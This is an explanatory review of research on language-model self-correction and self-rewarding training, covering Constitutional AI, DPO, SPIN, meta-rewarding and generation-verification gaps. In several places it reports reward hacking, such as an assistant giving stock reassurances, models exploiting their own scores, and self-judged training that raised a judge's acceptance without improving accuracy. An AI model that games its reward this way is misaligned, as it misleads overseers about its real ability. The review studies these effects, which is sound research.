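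Revision also requires extra calls to the model, which could be used for a majority vote instead. Jie Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate reached 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while a majority vote over the same number of responses reached 85.3% and 88.2%. They did not run the same comparison for a single model revising its own answers, but voting would probably win there too. One revision takes three calls and left GPT-3.5 at 75.1%, while a vote over three answers from a slightly earlier version of the model scored 82.5%.

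They also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's best results. The task was to write text containing every concept on a list, but the original prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. Only the feedback made this clear. Revision had raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. When the prompt stated the requirement from the start, a later version of the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

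The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which covers a handful of 2023 models and mostly short reasoning questions. Jie Huang and colleagues accepted that self-correction could improve style or safety, where models are better judges of their own output, and that it works for code when the model can see the results of running it.

### When self-correction works

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the research up to May 2024 and reached a similar verdict. In general tasks, they found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself using only feedback it had been prompted to write. They traced the conflicting claims to differences in what the experiments tested. In their view, a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give with the information available. For example, giving a model a search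 engine only for the revision is unfair, because it could have searched before answering. They criticized Self-Refine for weak initial prompts and classed Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment as unrealistic because it relied on the answer key, which nobody has in real use.

They did find that self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, when the answer splits into parts that the model can check separately, or when the model has had large-scale training in self-correction. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), from the same month as the survey, made the opposite claim in its title. But three months later, Kumar and his co-workers at Google DeepMind still knew of no major work that had achieved self-correction through prompting alone.

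Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct their own answers in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on MATH at its first attempt and 41.4% after being asked to revise. Its revisions fixed wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but made correct answers wrong on 15.8%.

Fine-tuning on the model's own successful corrections, as STaR would, made this worse. Every training example changed a wrong answer, and the trained model changed right answers to wrong ones on 19.6% of problems. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right fixed this, but the model then corrected very few answers, for a net gain of 0.4 points. The best fine-tuning method, which paired wrong solutions with right ones, gained 1.8 points.

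Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The model learned to fix the mistakes in its training data, but after training it made different mistakes. It could also do well in training by giving the best first answer it could and then repeating it. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts, so the model practises correcting the mistakes it actually makes. The first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the base model's. The second stage trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

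"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" (2024) reported a 15.6-point gain in self-correction on MATH over the base model. The base model's accuracy fell 11.2 points when it revised its answers, while the trained model's rose about 4.4. That smaller gain is still a real improvement, and at test time the model had no help beyond an instruction that its solution might contain an error. During training, a checker with the known answers had scored both its first answer and its revision.

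Using correction to produce training data combines the two lines of work from 2023. In *Re-ReST* (2024), a second model uses outside feedback to repair an agent's poor attempts, and the agent's training data includes the repaired attempts. The agent can therefore learn from tasks that it fails on its own.

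## Models that judge their own answers, 2024

Most chatbot requests, such as those for advice, explanations and drafts, have no answer key. By 2022 the usual way to train a model for such tasks was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Workers compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict the workers' preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This can take tens of thousands of human comparisons, and in 2024 several groups tried having the language model make the comparisons itself.

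### Constitutional AI, the precursor

Anthropic had already used a partial version of this approach in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels showing which answers were harmful. Instead, people wrote short principles in plain English, 16 for each of two stages. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

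1. Critique and revision: a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers ask it to criticize its answer under a randomly chosen principle, then to rewrite it. After several such passes, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
2. Comparison: the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the less harmful one under a principle. These choices train a reward model, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

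The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people supplied more than 40% of the comparisons. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm.

After too much training, the assistant began to answer most harmful prompts with stock phrases, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task.

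### The self-rewarding loop

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stayed fixed while the assistant trained against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University instead had a single model both write answers and score them, so that training might improve both skills. They argued that human ability may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model can't improve during training.

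They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on human seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. This consisted of 3,200 prompts with human-written answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the grades and explanations, and the researchers kept those that matched human rankings of the answers.
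2. Have another model, Llama 2-Chat, write new prompts similar to the seed prompts.
3. Sample four answers to each new prompt from the model in training.
4. Ask the same model to score each answer out of 5, three times, and average the scores.
5. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and discard the prompt if they tie.
6. Train the model to prefer the winner in each pair, then return to step 2 with the new model.

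The scoring prompt adds up five separate points, none of them specifically for correctness. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering the basics usefully, being well organized and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and being expertly tailored to the user with nothing superfluous.

The wording of this prompt strongly affected how often the model agreed with human rankings. The same model agreed on 65.1% of pairs with the additive version, but on only 26.6% with an earlier five-point prompt that described bands of quality.

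The researchers also used Llama 2-Chat to write the prompts and Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive versions during training and help decide when to stop.

### Direct preference optimization

Step 6 uses a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It minimizes this loss:

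L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- x is a prompt, y_w the winning answer and y_l the losing one. E means the average over all the pairs.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y. π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy made before this training began. A ratio above 1 means that training has made the answer more likely.
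- β controls how far the model can drift from the reference. A larger β keeps it closer. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives the probability that a judge would prefer the winner, and the loss is high when that probability is low.

Before training, the model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the winner ten times as likely as before and the loser a tenth as likely, then at β = 0.1 the value inside σ rises to 0.46, σ rises to 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.49.

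The formula comes from RLHF, where the aim is to earn a high reward r without moving far from the reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

That last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so the probability ratio can stand in for the reward. This is why Rafailov and colleagues call the language model "secretly a reward model".

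DPO was designed for human preferences, but its formula takes only a winning and a losing answer, regardless of who or what chose them. It doesn't use how far apart their scores are or whether either answer is right. If the judge picks the worse answer, DPO trains the model towards it. The losing answers are still useful. Yuan and colleagues found that training on high-scoring answers alone did not help.

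### What the self-rewarded rounds gained

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is fine-tuning on the human seed data. Only two rounds used the model's own scores.

| Measure | After seed data | After one self-rewarded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings (% of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
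| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, writing and knowledge (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's final win rate was 20.44%, higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and one 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). In a smaller blind test, the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts and also preferred the later versions.

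The model became a slightly better judge without new grading examples, but most of its judging skill came from people. Its agreement with human rankings was 65.1% without the grading examples in the seed data. Those examples added 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarded rounds together added another 3.0.

The model did not improve on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning questions, and its accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge fell. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. They thought this might be because the seed prompts contained too little reasoning. Poor judging may also have contributed, since the 2023 experiments on self-correction had found that models often can't tell when their own reasoning is wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as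 weak in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution.

### The reception in 2024

The paper's abstract encouraged ambitious readings. It opens with the claim that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and it ends with the possibility of models that "continually improve" at both answering and judging.

The Decoder's *Meta's Self-Rewarding LLMs are designed to overcome the limitations of human feedback* reported "a continuous improvement" in performance and said the model could in theory keep improving without human data. TechTalks' *How language models can teach themselves to follow instructions* said the method "continues to improve the model when applied multiple times". Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, made stronger claims in its post *Self-Rewarding LLM's*, where it saw "nearly unlimited potential" in the work and asked in the subtitle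 whether the method is "The Solution to AGI?" (artificial general intelligence).

Two rounds are weak evidence for continuous improvement. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and wrote that the effect "likely saturates in realistic scenarios". They had tried only one setting and did not know whether reward hacking could occur. They also warned that longer answers tend to get higher ratings, and said that using language models for both training and evaluation needed closer study.

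All three articles repeated some of these doubts, and their enthusiasm was mostly in the headlines and closing paragraphs. The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4 favours long answers and that a high AlpacaEval score might not mean good performance in practice. TechTalks warned of reward hacking and said it was unclear how many rounds would help. Even the post about AGI has a section headed "Healthy Skepticism".

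### SPIN, where the dataset always wins

Another paper from January 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* by Zixiang Chen, Yihe Deng and colleagues, used no scores. Its method, SPIN, starts with a dataset of prompts and good answers. For each prompt, it treats the dataset's answer as the winner and an answer from the model's previous version as the loser. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with that previous version as the reference model and a constant λ in place of β.

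One example prompt is about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer that it has no current data. The base model's answer gave invented, exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of training, the model's answer contained a disclaimer that it lacked the latest statistics, along with a general description.

Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. If p_t is the model after round t and p_data is the distribution of answers in the dataset, the ideal update is

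p_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · ( p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x) )^(1/λ)

If an answer is four times as likely under the dataset's distribution as under the model's, the update with λ = 2 doubles its weight before the probabilities are rescaled. When the two distributions match, the update leaves every weight unchanged. The dataset therefore limits how well the model can perform, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged.

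SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last two together added about 1.0. The model had already trained on the same dataset in the ordinary way, and in a separate test, two more passes of ordinary training added less than a point.

Chen and colleagues took the target answers in their experiment from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models, although they describe the target answers as human-written. The small model was learning to imitate a stronger one, so the experiment is closer to distillation than to self-improvement.

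### Training the judge as well

In July 2024, Tianhao Wu, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, including several of the self-rewarding researchers, identified "rapid saturation" as the weakness of the original method. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, they attributed it to the model's judging. Self-rewarding trains the model to write better answers but doesn't directly train it to judge them, so the scores soon stop being useful, or the model learns to exploit them.

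Their remedy gives the model a third role, as a judge of its own judgments. For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times, explaining each grade in writing. The researchers take the answer whose grades vary most and ask the model which of its judgments of that answer applies the scoring rules more accurately. The best and worst judgments form a DPO pair that trains the model to judge, alongside the usual pair that trains it to answer.

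They also changed how they chose answers, to stop the answers from growing longer. They picked the shortest answer among those scoring near the top as the winner, and the longest among those scoring near the bottom as the loser.

The base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, won 22.92% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. Fine-tuning it on the grading examples from the earlier paper raised this to 25.47%. The table shows the length-controlled win rate (%) after each later round. The self-rewarding method was given the same rule for choosing shorter answers.

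| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 |
| 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 |
| 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 |
| 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 |

In the fourth round, self-rewarding gained 0.6 points and meta-rewarding gained 4.0. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters under both methods. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, self-rewarding finished at 27.3% and meta-rewarding at 29.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

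The evidence that better judging explains the gain is less clear. Wu and colleagues had each model pick its best and worst answers from a set of seven, then compared its choices with GPT-4's. In the first two rounds, the meta-rewarded model agreed with GPT-4 five to seven percentage points more often than the self-rewarded model, but by the fourth the two were almost level, at 64.5% and 64.4%. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had already ranked, the meta-rewarded model's final agreement was 57.4%, against 53.0% for the self-rewarded model and 55.9% for the base model before any of this training. Its lead over the base model amounts to two or three pairs.

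Training the judge also soon stopped working. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and nearly 98% in the second. After two rounds, the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell a good answer from a better one. In rounds 3 and 4, the researchers trained only the model's ability to answer.

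### What an AI-judged leaderboard can show

AlpacaEval estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer one model's answers to another's on everyday prompts. This estimate is easy to obtain and somewhat informative, since human judges in the small test of the self-rewarding models ranked them in the same order. But a model can also win more often by matching GPT-4's biases, the best documented of which is a bias toward longer answers.

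The length-controlled win rate, introduced in April 2024, uses a statistical model to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its opponent's. The self-rewarding results came out earlier. In them, the win rate doubled while answers more than doubled in length, and the published figures don't show how much of the gain came from length.

Correcting win rates for answer length can change which model ranks higher. Wu and colleagues ran the fourth round of self-rewarding with different settings for the length rule. With the rule switched off, answers averaged 2,063 characters, the raw win rate was 36.1% and the length-controlled rate was 34.7%. With a strong preference for short answers, the average fell to 1,806 characters and the raw rate to 32.0%, but the length-controlled rate rose to 35.8%.

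Correcting for length doesn't remove any other biases that the training judge and GPT-4 share, such as a bias toward a confident tone. A judge from outside the loop isn't necessarily better, either. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model, to choose the pairs, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.6% after the first round, compared with 27.9% when it judged its own answers. They suspected that Starling was biased toward long answers.

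Leaderboards like AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the answers, are weakest as evidence of new ability. The self-rewarding model doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at grade-school mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 preferred its answers more often, and they may have become more useful in conversation, but the tests with known answers gave no sign that it could solve more problems.

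### How the training signal decays

When two answers are about equally good, the judge must still pick one as better, and DPO treats that near-random choice as a real preference. *CREAM* (2024) tries to reduce the effect of such pairs by having the previous round's model rank the same answers. If its ranking differs from the current model's, the pair counts for less in training.

Chosen and rejected answers become closer in quality as training goes on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had a separate model score both sets of answers. The gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Both answers come from the same model, so the rejected ones get better as the model improves. Training also makes the model's answers more alike.

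Each DPO training step moves the model along the difference between two directions, one that makes the preferred answer more likely and one that makes the rejected answer more likely. Wang and colleagues showed that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the update shrinks towards zero as the answers become more alike.

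The fix maintains a gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. The rejected answer comes from the original model whenever its worst attempt scores lower than the current model's. To find a better chosen answer, the method first trains a temporary model one step ahead and uses its best attempt if that scores higher than the current model's. With about the same amount of computing, this reached a 29.44% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. Ordinary self-rewarding had therefore lost its training signal well before the model reached any general limit, though the original model's poor answers cannot provide contrast indefinitely.

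There is also a theoretical case for optimism. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, and that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with each round. This helps explain why repeating the process can make up for a weak starting model. The results are also compatible with a plateau, because most of the exponential decline happens in the first few rounds, and halving the remaining error takes about four times as many samples.

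The scores can also keep rising after they stop tracking quality. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning suppressed, using the models' own verdicts as the training signal, and checked the answers against an answer key withheld from the judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers, and 55% of the wrong answers passed even when judges from three families had to agree.

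Twenty per cent is very low for GSM8K, and suppressing the reasoning makes this a harsh test. Zhou notes that the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy cannot exceed the model's error rate, so a model with 95% accuracy has a gap of at most five points. The gap can be largest on problems that the model usually gets wrong, where it also has the most to learn.

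## Why gains stop after a few rounds

A model's own judge can raise its accuracy only by rejecting wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Researchers can measure this effect before any training. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases its study of self-improvement on this measure, which it calls the generation-verification gap. The gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after its judge filters them, minus their accuracy before.

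### How the gap closes

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its judge passes 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 54 of the 70 it passes, or 77%, are correct, 17 points more than before filtering. If training makes the model write answers like those 70, it starts the next round at 77%.

The remaining errors are now harder for the judge to catch because they resemble the ones it let through. Suppose it still passes 90% of right answers but now passes 70% of wrong ones. Filtering then raises accuracy from 77% to only 81%. Once the judge passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering does not change accuracy and the gap is zero.

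Each filter multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after = odds before × (pass rate for right answers / pass rate for wrong answers)

That ratio is 2.25 in the first round of the example and about 1.29 in the second. Had it stayed at 2.25, accuracy would have reached 88% after two rounds and 94% after three. At the other extreme, if the judge's verdict on a given answer never changed and training exactly reproduced the answers it passed, the gap would disappear after one round, because the judge would already have passed every remaining error.

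The formal definition covers any way of weighting answers, including a simple pass or fail:

gap = J(f_w) − J(f), where f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to question x, w is the weight the judge gives that answer (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and J is average accuracy. Training should raise average accuracy by at least the gap, minus any loss from copying the filtered answers imperfectly.

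Fine-tuning also changes things unrelated to judging, so it helps to measure the gap separately from the training result. After one round, two of the models that Song and colleagues trained were more accurate than the filtered answers they had learned from. The extra accuracy came from learning to format answers the way the scoring program expected.

A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap of more than one point, however good its judge. The study therefore also reports a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the maximum possible improvement. A model that goes from 60% to 77% gains 17 of a possible 40 points, a relative gap of 43%.

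### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, before any tuning for chat. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer in one of three ways:

- Multiple choice: compare the probabilities that the model gives to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect" as its verdict.
- Written judgment: have the model justify its view briefly, then give a verdict or a score out of 10.
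- Tournament: have the model compare answers in pairs, with the winners going on to the next round.

Real gaps were much smaller than the one in the example. On GSM8K, most were under 5 points, and none of these methods produced a gap of 8. The table shows the Qwen-1.5 models, filtered by a written score of at least 8 out of 10.

| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
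| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The absolute gap barely changes above 4 billion parameters, while the relative gap mostly rises. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount. The evidence for an exact law is weak. The trend dips at 7 billion parameters, depends on the judging method, and disappeared in the chat-tuned Qwen models they tested.

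They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as examples. Their GSM8K results support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but with multiple-choice judging, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had gaps of up to 4.6 and 2.3 points respectively. Whether a small model has a usable gap seems to depend on the judging method.

The pattern was more regular when models judged each other's answers. A larger judge produced a larger gap on the same model's answers. With the same judge, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers got larger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. As a model improves, the gap therefore shrinks unless its judge improves too.

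Some tasks have no gap. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. Nearly every other model also gained less than a point or lost accuracy. Filtering helps so little here because a model that has never learned a fact can't check it either.

A model may be unable to check its own answers even on a task like sudoku, where checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. On 288 4-by-4 puzzles, having models filter their own answers raised Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to about 26% and Llama-3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2%. Smaller models gained almost nothing, and Llama-3 70B, which was as poor at solving the puzzles as Llama-3.1 70B, did slightly worse after filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains many examples of mathematics being checked but few of sudoku.

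### Two or three rounds, whatever the size

Song and colleagues ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In all four, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in the larger models. On MATH, the gap closed in four rounds.

Those runs used written verdicts. With multiple-choice judging, the gap nearly disappeared after one round. Written verdicts slightly improve accuracy on most questions, whereas multiple choice pushes the answers to individual questions towards all right or all wrong in the first round, which leaves little for a second round to change.

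The suggested cause of the plateau is a loss of variety in the model's answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose with each round for small k and fell for large k. The model was more often right on its first try, but it left more questions unsolved even after many tries. If the judge rejects a rare correct answer and accepts a common wrong one, training makes the correct answer rarer still, until the model consistently gives the wrong one.

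Song and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the judge. When they used an answer key, pass@k at large k did not fall. When Qwen-1.5 72B judged the smaller model's answers, pass@k fell again, because even the stronger judge accepted some wrong answers. This is good evidence that the judge's mistakes cause the loss of variety, but weaker evidence that the loss of variety causes the plateau, since a judge that can no longer spot the remaining errors would cause both the loss and the plateau.

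Combining judging methods can widen the gap, because different methods miss different errors. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points with multiple choice, 2.8 with written scores, and 7.7 when only answers that passed both were kept. These gaps were measured before training, so the experiment did not test whether a combined judge would also keep producing gains for more rounds.

### A plateau with an answer key

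Gains level off even when models train against an answer key, so mistaken verdicts can't be the only problem. ReST-EM had already shown this, and *Progress or Regress?* (Ting Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) found the same with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and the programming problems of MBPP. The paper describes its loop as using no external signals, but the loop used known answers to decide which samples to keep.

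Researchers in one study first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's own solutions. In later rounds, the model wrote 50 answers per problem, and the researchers trained it on the correct ones, on DPO pairs of a right and a wrong answer, or alternated between the two methods. Pass@1 rose, then flattened or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. In their best rounds, Llama-2 7B went from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K and Mistral 7B from 61.8% to 72.8%. Gains on MATH and MBPP were much smaller.

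Overfitting, the suspected cause in ReST-EM, is the more likely explanation for this plateau. The generation-verification gap can't explain it, because checking against an answer key still separates right answers from wrong ones as long as the model makes mistakes.

Ting Wu and colleagues then examined where the higher scores came from, using Mistral 7B for all of these tests. They took the problems that the model got wrong after the initial fine-tuning but right after several rounds, and gave the earlier model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues concluded that the rounds had mostly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already produce, an effect now called sharpening.

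The result is weak evidence on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would almost certainly produce a correct answer within 64 tries. It is stronger evidence on GSM8K and MATH, whose answers are hard to guess.

Answers also became more alike. Ting Wu and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences, the similarity of meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations in mathematical solutions. Variety fell on all three measures under every training method they tested, for both correct and incorrect answers.

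This result can be reconciled with *Mind the Gap*, where an answer key prevented the loss of variety, because the two studies measured variety differently. *Mind the Gap* used pass@k at large k, which can stay the same even when a model loses four of its five ways of solving a problem. An answer key seems to preserve the range of problems a model can solve without preserving the variety of its solutions to each one.

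The third test was whether the gains carried over to other problems. After training on GSM8K, the model took the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Training on correct answers alone, or alternating with DPO, lowered its overall accuracy. DPO on its own raised it. In all three cases, the difference between the easiest and hardest levels grew, as measured by

disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

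Ting Wu and colleagues interpret this as models improving on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the measure alone can't establish that. If a model's accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on level 1 and stayed at 10% on level 5, its disparity would rise from 0.75 to 0.80 even though it hadn't got worse at either level. The fall in overall accuracy under two of the methods is stronger evidence of harm.

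### A formula for the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where self-judged training levels off. They track two quantities, both based on how improbable the model finds an answer:

- Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average for answers that the model writes in one try.
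- Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the average for answers that it selects. The model writes several, discards those it scores poorly, and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty per token.

Lower uncertainty stands for greater ability, so a model whose selected answers are better than its first tries has U_s above U_v. Training on the selected answers lowers both. The main assumption is that the difference between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives the change:

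rate of change of U_s = −α (kG − b)

rate of change of U_v = −β (kG − b)

The constants α and β determine how quickly each uncertainty falls, k is how strongly the gap drives training, and b sets the point at which it stops doing so. Since the model's first tries improve faster than its selected answers (α is larger than β), the gap closes as training goes on, and the closing gap slows the training down. The solution is an exponential decay:

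G(t) = G_end + (G_start − G_end) · e^(−k(α − β)t), with G_end = b/k

The total fall in solver uncertainty is (G_start − G_end) · α / (α − β). Suppose, for example, that the gap shrinks from 10 units to 2 and α is three times β. Solver uncertainty then falls by 12 units and verifier uncertainty by 4, and further training reduces neither any more. If the other values are the same, solver uncertainty falls more in a model that starts with a wider gap.

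Exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in measured uncertainty when the small model Phi-4-mini was trained for ten epochs (passes of training) on MATH and GSM8K with two judging methods. The model's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. For a 1-billion-parameter model that had been through only pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per epoch, which halves the remaining distance to its limit about every three epochs. A version that had already been through reinforcement learning changed far more slowly, as expected of a model near its limit.

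The good fit is less impressive than it sounds, because an exponential curve with adjustable constants will match almost any quantity that falls quickly and then levels off, and ten points are not many to test it on. The measurements also come from the questions used in training, and training minimizes the quantity being measured, verifier uncertainty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they chose equations that describe the curve instead of deriving them from how a network learns. The formula may help estimate from a few early epochs when to stop training, but it does not explain why a judge stops finding errors. Uncertainty can also fall while a model assigns more confidence to wrong answers.

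They also tested whether outside help raises the limit by replacing some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, which makes this partly distillation. On MATH, this added about 1 point for Phi-4-mini and 3 for Llama-3.2 3B. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 was only slightly more accurate than the small models became on their own, one model's score barely changed and the other's fell by 0.8 points. The equations imply that the timing of the outside answers shouldn't matter. Mostly it didn't, although Llama scored 2 points higher on MATH when it got them at the start than when it got them late.

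### Training the judge

If the loop stops because the judge can't find the remaining errors, a better judge should restart it. Meta-rewarding was a 2024 attempt at this, but its judge soon stopped being useful. Two papers from 2026 use known answers instead.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Yuxin Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of training on the same mathematics problems. Both use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an external verifier scores each output. One rewards the model for solving a problem. The other shows the model one of its own solutions and rewards it for correctly judging whether the solution is right. A program determines the correct verdict by comparing the solution with the known answer. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always gave the same verdict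 would be correct only half the time.

The table shows results, in per cent, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Judging accuracy is measured on solutions that another model wrote, and solving accuracy is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Measure | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, before training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Judging, after training to solve | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
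| Judging, after training to judge | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Solving, after training to judge | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Solving, after alternating the two | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Training a model only to judge solutions made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them. Its solutions were also much shorter, about a quarter as long for the largest model. Chen and colleagues think the model learns to notice its own mistakes as it works. When they gave the models partial solutions with planted errors, the one trained to judge recovered more often, which supports this explanation.

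The paper also claims that the reverse doesn't hold, and that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model a better judge. That is true of the two smaller models. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 from training to judge. Alternating the two gave gains of 1 to 2.5 points over training only to solve, but took some extra computing. Every training problem needs a known answer. The runs also started from untrained copies and lasted a fixed 1,000 steps, so they show that alternating gives a higher score for the same number of steps, but not that it helps a model improve after a plateau.

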